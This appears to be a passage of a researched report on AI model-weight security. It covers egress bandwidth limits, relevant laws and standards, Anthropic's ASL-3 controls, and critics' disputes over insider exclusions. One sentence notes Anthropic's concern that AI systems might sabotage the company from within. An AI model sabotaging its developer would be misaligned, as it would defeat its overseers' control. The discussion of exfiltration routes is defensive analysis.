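| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Output rate limiting is an example, with no figure |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | None named |
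| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, after amendments | None named |

The EU's code supplements the AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not specify how. Developers who sign the code, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

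A signatory first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It then adopts a list of measures from an appendix. For unreleased weights, these include encryption, a register of every place copies exist, and alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the signatory doesn't manage. The signatory must also harden the interfaces through which people and software reach the weights, and the appendix lists output rate limiting as one example of how to reduce the risk of exfiltration.

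This is weaker than the cap in the SL5 draft. The code doesn't set a rate, and it doesn't require a combined limit across all interfaces or enforcement in hardware. A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so a company with no outbound limit could still comply if it secured its interfaces in some other way. In practice, the code treats an outbound limit as one reasonable option, much as RAND did at SL3.

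California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for preventing anyone inside or outside the company from modifying or transferring unreleased weights without authorisation. The law doesn't prescribe those practices, so a company could describe its encryption and access controls without mentioning outbound traffic.

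If a developer includes an outbound limit in its framework, SB 53 can make that voluntary commitment enforceable. Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This also gives cautious developers a reason to keep the wording vague, since they can be penalised for exceeding a specific limit they publish. The law lets developers redact details to protect their security, and they would probably redact the exact size of a cap.

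SB 53's reporting rules are unlikely to reveal whether an outbound limit has failed. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a theft that had caused neither might not have to report it as one.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a somewhat stronger security provision. It called for large developers to have reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections that would reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. The governor signed the law in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's disclosure model. Neither version includes outbound limits.

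A developer could satisfy these texts on paper without making its weights much safer. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for a company safety framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels and would not recommend it if regulation didn't call for such a document.

### Government guidance

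US and UK guidance on protecting weights is voluntary, and some of it is for organisations other than the leading developers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with the NSA and agencies from allied countries for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. According to SecurityWeek, the guidance covers protecting model weights, alongside measures such as access controls, logging and penetration tests. It recommends keeping weights in an isolated, restricted zone and hardening the interfaces that reach them, but it sets no maximum outbound volume.

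NIST's 2026 draft comes closer to requiring outbound limits. It responds to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The draft describes "data transfer nodes", the gateways that move large datasets in and out of a data center, and says that operators at some high-security sites can limit the rate of traffic through the inbound and outbound gateways. This is the draft's only reference to such an egress limit, and it presents the limit as an option, without a figure or any guidance on when to use it.

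The draft also lists rate limiting among the functions of an AI gateway, the system that receives customers' requests. Limits on requests mainly prevent overload and slow distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. They affect outbound volume only indirectly, because a request can produce a short answer or a very long one.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that insiders can take massive amounts of data quickly, which is the problem a cap addresses, but their chapter on solutions doesn't recommend one. They propose closer monitoring and logging, repeated identity checks for every user and device, and chips that keep data encrypted and isolated while processing it. The paper is a preliminary threat analysis intended as groundwork for later guidelines. NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026, so a firmer recommendation could still follow.

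More specific guidance would fill a gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the security standards data centers commonly use were not designed for training AI models. The think tank argues that AI training sites concentrate so much value that their operators have to expect determined state attackers and sophisticated insiders.

The UK's voluntary code on the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, suggests limiting how often outsiders can query a model, to make the model harder to reverse engineer or corrupt. Like the request limits in the NIST draft, this targets misuse of the service and wouldn't stop someone with access to the weights file from copying it.

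The UK government has since begun work that deals with weights directly. In January 2026 it opened a call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, which ran until 28 February. According to techUK (2026), a trade association, the call is part of a research programme that will develop and test ways to secure AI infrastructure. The science ministry runs the programme with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The call lists the theft of weights among the possible results of an attack, and notes that it is particularly difficult to protect weights strongly without undermining performance and availability. It gathers evidence for the programme and imposes no requirements on developers.

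## What did Anthropic put in place in May 2025?

Anthropic introduced its egress controls under its own policy, as part of the ASL-3 safeguards it announced on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). No law or public standard required it to limit outbound traffic at the time. Anthropic first applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which it released at the same time as the announcement. They include deployment measures, which make it harder for users to get help with weapons, and security measures, which protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 new security controls.

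Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the release, presents the decision as a precaution. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could give this much help. The model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tests, and some outside testers told the company that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested.

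Although the safeguards were a precaution, Anthropic's own rules did not allow it to release Opus 4 without ASL-3 or temporary measures of equal strength. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it, and Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4. The company was free to relax the protections later, and said it might do so if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

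### What the ASL-3 Security Standard requires

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. Its ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal the weights. The standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It covers state-sponsored hackers only when they use broad, untargeted techniques.

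The standard excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example by using new methods of attack or recruiting an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. Anthropic excluded these groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

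A footnote limits the category of employees to "basic" insiders, who have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process the weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, even though they are the people best placed to copy the weights. It also excludes any insider working for a state.

This exclusion was new in version 2.2 and drew criticism. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at the weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to such widespread use. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. ASL-3 security also applies to models that could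 do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, but the company's main worry about those models was that AI systems might sabotage it from within, which generally requires no theft.

Anthropic has to meet four criteria:

- **Threat modelling.** It must work out who might attack, what they would want and how they would get it.
- **Security frameworks.** It must follow recognised industry practice on access control, secure development and monitoring, and extend it where needed.
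- **Audits.** It must have plans to audit the design and operation of its security program.
- **Third-party environments.** It must document how its models will meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's systems.

Most of these leave a lot to judgement. The main number in the standard is for staffing. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2%. RAND suggests that a security team at SL3 should have at least 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is more. The two percentages are close, but Anthropic's includes "security-adjacent" roles.

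Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the company has met the standard. They report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults, and must renew it at least once a year. The policy also calls for a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this review doesn't cover whether the company's security works.

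### An egress limit was Anthropic's choice

The standard does not mention egress or bandwidth limits. The closest provision is that Anthropic expects to minimise and monitor access to the weights. The standard also directs Anthropic to align "where appropriate" with existing guidance, including RAND's 2024 report and NIST SP 800-53. Neither would commit Anthropic to a bandwidth cap, because RAND's report makes one optional at SL3 and the NIST catalogue does not call for one.

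Earlier versions of the policy did not require a limit either, although the first was more specific about other measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, drew on the then-unfinished RAND report. Under its ASL-3 commitments, staff would access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and Anthropic would limit queries per set of credentials. Both measures later appeared in RAND's SL3. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced much of this detail with requirements about outcomes so that it could change its safeguards more easily as it learned more.

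Anthropic's commitment in May 2025 was therefore to protect the weights against the listed attackers, and it chose egress controls as one way to do so. It could have loosened or dropped the controls without breaking version 2.2, as long as it still judged the weights to be highly protected. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep improving the controls, but it gave no target or date. It has since restructured the whole policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

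### How Anthropic described the control

Anthropic planned its defences around six kinds of attack. Intruders might compromise employees' devices, tamper with software the company depends on, break into an office or attack its cloud systems. Once inside, they might expand their access and finally copy data out, which is the only step that egress controls address.

The other three controls that Anthropic described in detail mostly work earlier:

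- An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically.
- Company devices run only approved software.
- Sensitive code changes need extra review.

Anthropic said many of its controls followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations, but it called the egress control "more unique" and "experimental".

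Anthropic called the egress controls "preliminary". It described only the detection and blocking of unusual bandwidth use as working. It also wrote of limiting the rate of outbound traffic, so some rate limits were probably in force. But it expected these limits to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time", which implies that they were not yet that low.

The daily egress limit, multiplied by the number of days an intruder could go undetected, must be less than the effective size of the weights. If that size is 100 GB and Anthropic would catch an intruder within 30 days, the limit must be below about 3.3 GB a day. If the intruder could stay hidden for three years, it must be below about 91 MB a day.

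RAND warns that most advanced persistent threats, highly capable groups that maintain long-term access to a network, go undiscovered for years. The ASL-3 standard doesn't cover such attackers, so Anthropic could meet it with a much looser bandwidth limit than it would need against a leading state. Anthropic published neither the limit nor the detection time it assumed.

The only benefit Anthropic reported having already seen was a better understanding of its own network. It called the controls a "forcing function" because imposing them required it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems and to control those flows. Doing so had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

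That is plausible even for a loose limit. Suppose a backup job sends 300 GB out of a secure environment every night. A low limit would stop the job, but raising the limit to let it run would give a thief more bandwidth for stealing data. Engineers therefore have to find the job and move, shrink or exempt it. RAND's SL4 calls for similar knowledge, since it requires a developer to be able to match every communication with the protected setup to a small set of well-understood uses.

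Exemptions particularly weaken bandwidth limits, because a single route that isn't counted can carry the whole file. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work, but did not say which controls had exceptions, so it is unclear whether the egress limits had any.

Anthropic also described the controls as a step towards an air gap, which it said might eventually be necessary. An air gap would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, which amounts to an outbound network limit of zero. A company that lowers its limit gradually can find out which work would break before the limit reaches zero. Version 2.2 already gives a single-purpose isolated network as an example of a temporary measure if Anthropic cannot meet ASL-3 security in time.

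Third-party auditors reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 security controls and made what the company called important suggestions. Anthropic also used penetration testers, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses. It did not say whether the auditors or testers had tested the egress controls or tried to get a large file past them. The evidence that the egress controls existed and worked as described in May 2025 is therefore Anthropic's own account, which it has since expanded in its Risk Reports.

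### Copies on partners' systems

Anthropic allows its models to run in partners' environments, where a limit on Anthropic's own environments does not protect copies of the weights. The fourth criterion of the standard covers these partner environments.

Its report has a table that matches security measures to the criteria. The entry for third-party environments states that partners must implement "equivalent security controls" and gives nine examples:

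- multi-factor authentication
- code review by several people
- role-based access
- integrity verification
- logical separation
- insider threat protections
- audit logging
- penetration testing
- approval controls for access to model deployments

None of these limits how much data can leave.

Anthropic's table leaves unclear whether partners had egress limits. The nine measures are examples, and Anthropic states that the table does not include every control. It omits even Anthropic's own egress controls, which the report describes first among its key security improvements. "Equivalent" controls might include egress limits, or Anthropic might have accepted other protections in their place.

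Anthropic was more specific about its deployment measures. In a similar table, it says that its classifiers are consistent across environments and that offline monitoring covers all of them, with some technical differences. A similar statement about egress limits would have shown whether the limits applied to partners, without revealing a threshold that could help an attacker.

### How the control compares with SL3 and SL4

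ASL-3 and SL3 belong to separate systems, and meeting one does not mean meeting the other. The table compares Anthropic's egress control with the measures RAND proposes at SL3 and SL4.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Most non-state groups, untargeted state hacking, employees without access to systems that process weights | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including staff with sensitive access | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers |
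| Boundary | Secure environments that hold weights; extent undisclosed | The environment where researchers run code, if the developer chooses a cap | All continuous connections out of a protected setup |
| Hard cap or detection | Detection and blocking, with lower rate limits expected later | Optional cap, plus detection of unusual traffic | Hard cap, plus detection |
| Hardware or software | Undisclosed | Software | Hardware |
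| Stated number | None | Example: less than 1% of the weights' size a year | Example: 5% a year |

ASL-3 and SL3 differ most clearly in how they treat insiders. RAND's optional cap is meant for researchers who work directly with the weights. Under ASL-3, those researchers count as sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic does not have to defend against. An egress limit might still stop one of them from stealing the weights, because it can apply to traffic regardless of who sends it.

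SL3 also bars everyone, including authorised staff, from reading the weights directly. Anthropic's two-person rule controls who gets access and for how long. The company did not say whether an approved employee could then open the file or could use it only through the restricted interface it had promised in its 2023 policy. Its public account therefore does not establish that it met SL3.

The part of the control that Anthropic described as working in May 2025 is close to SL3's automated monitoring. Anthropic's plan to limit total outflow so tightly that even an attacker who had got past most other defences would be slowed down resembles SL4. RAND's version of that idea, a hardware cap on every continuous connection, is stricter.

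A finished cap of that kind would still be only one of many SL4 measures. RAND also calls for isolated storage, specialised hardware and, when available, confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. That part runs only approved code and outputs only the model's responses. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights would have to wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see and block them. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere.

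SL4 is also defined by the state-level attackers it should stop, but ASL-3 is not meant to stop states that target Anthropic. Anthropic's policy left protection against those states to a future ASL-4 standard, which the company had not yet written in detail. Anthropic did not claim to have reached SL4.

Starting early on an SL4-type measure is still consistent with RAND's advice. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but it says developers that may have to climb several levels within a few years may need to start early on measures that take a long time to implement. An outbound cap is one of these measures, because a developer has to trace and reduce its legitimate traffic before it can set a low limit.

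## Did outside analysts accept Anthropic's claim to meet its standard?

Several outside analysts doubted that Anthropic met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or suspected that it did so only by narrowing the standard. They worked mainly from public documents, and none reported testing Anthropic's security or examining its egress controls, so much of the dispute is about what the company had promised.

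### The list Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish a more comprehensive list of the ASL-3 security measures it had implemented once RAND's report was out. Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, five months after the report. A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, then complained that the list had never appeared. In Anthropic's defence, it had promised to list only measures it had implemented, and it did not have to finish implementing ASL-3 until a model required it.

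The critic also found the new policy vaguer than the old one. Another forum member replied that it was clearer about what mattered most, namely which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it had to check its defences. The critic was persuaded, and agreed that a company could waste effort by committing to particular measures before it knew which would work best. But the critic added that a strong commitment of this kind requires external auditing.

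The May 2025 report supplied part of the missing list. It described four controls in detail and named dozens of other measures, such as network segmentation, intrusion detection and honeypots (decoy systems that alert defenders when attacked). It summarised most of the others in a few words, to save space and because security professionals would already know them. Readers can see what kinds of control Anthropic used, but not how strictly it applied them.

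Anthropic also listed four certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, that require outside audits. Those audits cover general security practices but don't test whether a company can keep out the attackers named in the ASL-3 standard.

In May 2024 Anthropic said that about 8% of its employees worked in security-adjacent areas and that it expected the share to grow. But a year later it reported 5.2%, although the number of those employees may still have risen as the company grew.

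### The insider exclusion

Critics objected more strongly to the exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic added days before announcing that it had met the standard. Anthropic had promised in the October 2024 text to mitigate "most insider risk". In its log of policy updates, Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote.

The day after the Opus 4 release, Greenblatt (2025) argued in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that the change might be large. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights, or how many employees could access one. If the phrase covered everyone who works with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, it might exclude a large share of the technical staff.

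Greenblatt's main practical objection was that outside attackers often hack an employee and use that person's access. He doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised criminals if it was not protected against its own engineers. He also thought the exclusion removed a useful check. Security-minded employees can judge a company's defences by asking how they would steal the weights, but the answer matters less if the company never promised to stop them.

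Greenblatt rejected Anthropic's explanation that neither of the dangers that trigger ASL-3 depends much on employees stealing weights. He argued that thieves might take a model for its commercial value and that it could then spread to people who want weapons. He also pointed out that ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, and by then the model might speed up AI research considerably. He thought the lower standard was defensible for the weapons threshold but too weak for the research threshold.

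The timing also made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had earlier breached its own policy. The security measures it had ready when it found that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 security might have met only the narrower standard, in which case it might have been out of compliance until it changed the policy. Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations: Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after changing the policy. He had no direct evidence of a breach, and he complained partly that outsiders had to take the company's word for it. He added that other companies had made weaker security commitments.

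About three months later, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, reached a similar conclusion in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. He called the exclusion "dubious" because it probably applied to many people, any of whom an attacker might hack. He presumed from the timing that Anthropic had made the change because it could not meet the old standard, but Anthropic has given a different reason.

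The hacking argument has merit, but it does not show that Anthropic broke version 2.2. The standard requires Anthropic to stop criminal groups, including one that takes over an engineer's account. Compliance therefore depends on whether Anthropic's controls can stop such a group, even though they don't have to stop the engineer. Two of them could help. A thief with one stolen account would still need a second person's approval to reach the weights, and an egress limit applies to traffic from any account. Neither Greenblatt nor Stein-Perlman discussed these controls in making the argument, and Anthropic has not published enough about them to show how much they would help.

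### Cloud partners and physical access

A later dispute concerned people who don't work for Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He had sent Anthropic a similar text one to two months before, and Stein-Perlman had raised the issue publicly before that.

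Habryka noted that the standard's list of attackers includes corporate espionage teams. He argued that this must include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude in their own data centers. These companies are not state-backed, and he did not think they fit the standard's exception for about ten unusually capable groups, because if Amazon and Google counted as that capable, the list of such groups would be much longer than ten.

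Because Claude is offered in many cloud regions, he then inferred that copies of the weights sit in many ordinary data centers, without the extra precautions of high-security government facilities. He argued that an espionage team with a senior executive's support could get almost unlimited physical access to these machines. The team could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice. With that much access, it could probably read the weights out of a machine's memory.

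For this last step, he relied partly on an Anthropic paper about confidential inference, which means running a model so that even the hardware's operator cannot read the weights. Most of the paper's recommendations were not standard practice in data centers, and he took its framing as a sign that Anthropic's own providers did not fully follow them. He cited no contract, audit or inspection. In a postscript, he guessed that Microsoft's data centers were weak enough to let in other attackers too, but said he was not at all confident of this.

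Egress controls would do little against the attack he described. A team inside the data center could carry the weights out on a drive, and its employer would also run the network equipment that enforced any limit.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He said that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named, and that he could not discuss specific partnerships. Clinton did not mention egress limits, though his reply was the closest Anthropic staff came in the exchange to saying that partners have them. He added by email that the May change excluding sophisticated insiders dealt with Habryka's concerns.

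Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, likewise replied that the scenario was out of scope. He considered "insider" a natural term for anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, and cited a definition from the US agency CISA. Habryka answered that he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that none of them read the policy that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while those he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the partner staff who fell under the exclusion.

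It then emerged that the two men had different kinds of access in mind. The footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data center technician might have just by being able to walk up to a server. Karnofsky had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves. He said that even after asking around, he was not sure why the footnote used the broader wording. The choice of reading changes who the standard covers:

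| Person | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's reading | Footnote read literally, with partner staff as insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer authorised to access the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Partner's technician with physical access to the machines but no authorisation to access the weights | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Partner's executive authorised to access the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |

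The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading of who counts as an insider. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and its published explanation for the exclusion mentions only the small number of employees who might be able to steal a model. Neither passage suggests that Anthropic had partners' executives in mind.

Karnofsky's clarification narrowed the disagreement to how well Anthropic was protected against partner employees with physical but unauthorised access. He said he regarded such employees as in scope and had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He guessed that they would find it quite difficult to extract the weights. He added that the decision was not his and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was protected to that degree, but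 did not know how to take the question further.

Neither Habryka's post nor the replies to it included evidence that could settle whether Anthropic had breached its standard. Clinton was well placed to know what the partners had done, but gave no details. Habryka accepted that publishing details could help attackers, but remained sceptical. The exchange showed that Anthropic's policy was unclear about a large group of people, and Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise it.

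### How likely was such a theft?

Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. In a Twitter exchange that Habryka reproduced, the entrepreneur Max Hodak argued more bluntly that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any gain.

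Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely. He gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He cited Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a precedent for a large company taking such a risk. These percentages are guesses, but his main point does not depend on them, because Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams in general, not just those likely to attack.

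The low probability matters more for judging how much harm a breach would do. At this level of capability, Karnofsky was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and a theft by Microsoft would not directly give them the weights. Habryka did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He wanted the company either to exempt the big cloud providers openly or to define "insider" clearly, so that outsiders could rely on what the policy said.

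If Anthropic had been found non-compliant and could not put equally strong temporary measures in place, version 2.2 would have required it to delete the weights. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the required protections were not ready in time. But the policy left questions of interpretation to Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer, who also had to check major deployment contracts against it. Outsiders who disputed the meaning of "insider" had no way to get a ruling.

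In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written after Anthropic replaced the policy in 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the implementation of ASL-3 safeguards among the old policy's successes. But he objected that Anthropic had changed the requirements somewhat when they were inconvenient.

### Estimates of security levels

Some analysts have judged AI developers' security more broadly, several of them using RAND's scale. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said that Anthropic's security effort had grown from two part-time people when he worked on it to a few dozen staff under Clinton. Ladish had left in 2022 and said that his remarks about the company reflected an outsider's understanding.

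Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, assessed the industry as a whole in her talk *Security* (2025), eight days after Anthropic activated ASL-3. She estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, where an egress limit around a data center would not protect them. RAND rules out this practice from SL2 upwards.

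Thiergart said this was her own estimate and that the information was not public. Her task force brings together about 40 people from across the industry, so she probably knew more than someone reading company reports. But she did not say which level Anthropic or any other company had reached, or discuss egress controls. Her estimate is compatible with Anthropic's claim, because ASL-3 does not cover some of the insiders whom RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

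Stein-Perlman assessed companies by name. He considered SL3 the right level for mid-2025 models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them.

| Developer | Its claim in mid-2025 | Stein-Perlman's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but the insider exclusion is dubious |
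| OpenAI | Has sufficiently minimised the risks | No substantive detail; probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Has implemented SL2 | Credible, but too low for its current models |
| xAI | Can stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information | Very implausible |

He based these judgments on what the companies had published and did not examine egress controls at any of them. He guessed OpenAI's level on RAND's scale, the only level he assigned without a matching claim from the company.

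The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers far more than security. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, which came from public material and a survey that Anthropic completed. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. None of the index's 37 indicators has weight security or egress controls in its title, although reviewers may have considered security under a broader heading such as "risk treatment", so the grades are poor evidence about whether Anthropic can prevent theft of its model weights.

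The index is more informative about how reviewers viewed the company's promises. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as dangers approached. Reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits, but urged it to restore the credibility of its commitments.

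SaferAI and METR, which also assess AI developers, do not appear to have published ratings of Anthropic's weight security or egress controls.

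## What has Anthropic disclosed since, and what is still unknown?

Anthropic still lists egress limits among its main protections for model weights, but it has not published how low they are, what they cover or how well they work. Most of its disclosures since 2025 are in two kinds of document it introduced in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The rewrite also loosened the security commitment that the limits help to meet.

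### How version 3 changed the commitment

Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard for any model that required it, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

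The two sets of plans differ considerably on security:

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe caused by individuals or small teams much more likely |
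| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Probably security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious security research projects, and log and analyse all critical AI development | Probably SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest level of access |

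Neither column mentions egress limits. Only the recommendations refer to SL4, which indirectly implies a limit because RAND's SL4 includes a hardware cap on egress. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, and a developer could argue that its security was "roughly in line" with SL4 without a cap.

Anthropic kept ASL-3 as a name for its current protections and dropped the list of required controls, which it had found too rigid. It now promises to keep its measures at least as robust as they are. It hopes and expects that the weights will remain highly protected against most attackers, but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness. Version 3 therefore commits Anthropic mainly to maintaining its controls, whereas version 2.2 committed it to a result and let it choose the controls.

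This makes Anthropic's commitment to the egress limits slightly firmer than it was in 2025. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in one of its new Risk Reports, it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It would have to disclose dropping the limits altogether, but it could raise them tenfold and still match its description, which contains no number.

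Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The revisions changed some capability thresholds and the rules on who sees and reviews the Risk Reports, but not the security commitment.

### Egress limits in the Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk. An appendix to the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, describes ten "notable security controls", starting with egress bandwidth controls. Anthropic describes these in one sentence, as network-level restrictions on how fast data can leave sensitive environments. Anthropic says they make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect.

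The controls seem to have become an established part of Anthropic's security. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of 17 kinds of security measure it planned for ASL-3, and none was an egress limit. By May 2025 it had "preliminary" controls, and in February 2026 it no longer used that word, though this doesn't show that the limits had become tighter. In February 2026 Anthropic also left out its earlier expectation that the limits would get lower over time, and it did not mention automatic blocking. These omissions may mean nothing, because the February disclosure was only one sentence long.

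"Multi-terabyte" implies a size of at least 2 TB. If a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, as RAND assumes, the effective weight size of a 2 TB model is about 200 GB.

Two of the other controls block routes that a network limit might miss. Someone with a stolen cloud account might be able to copy a file directly from Anthropic's storage to their own at the same cloud provider, without using a connection that Anthropic meters. Anthropic says it prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from an unapproved network location, even if the login details are valid.

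The appendix also gives a new reason for excluding sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the scope of ASL-3. In May 2025, Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level didn't warrant protection against such insiders. In February 2026, it said that defending against both groups would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The two explanations are compatible, but in the second Anthropic admits more plainly that some people could probably steal the weights.

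The second Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. A blog post on its security content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten controls, again starting with egress limits, and gives no figure for those limits. In February, only one of the ten entries, on two-person approval, had a marked redaction. The post says that this time Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The public therefore can't tell whether the egress limits are among them.

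According to the same post, Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. It expects the problem to get harder because attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways to get at a model's capabilities. Anthropic is also adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. This expansion may matter most for egress limits, because every new site that holds a copy of the weights is another boundary the limits must cover.

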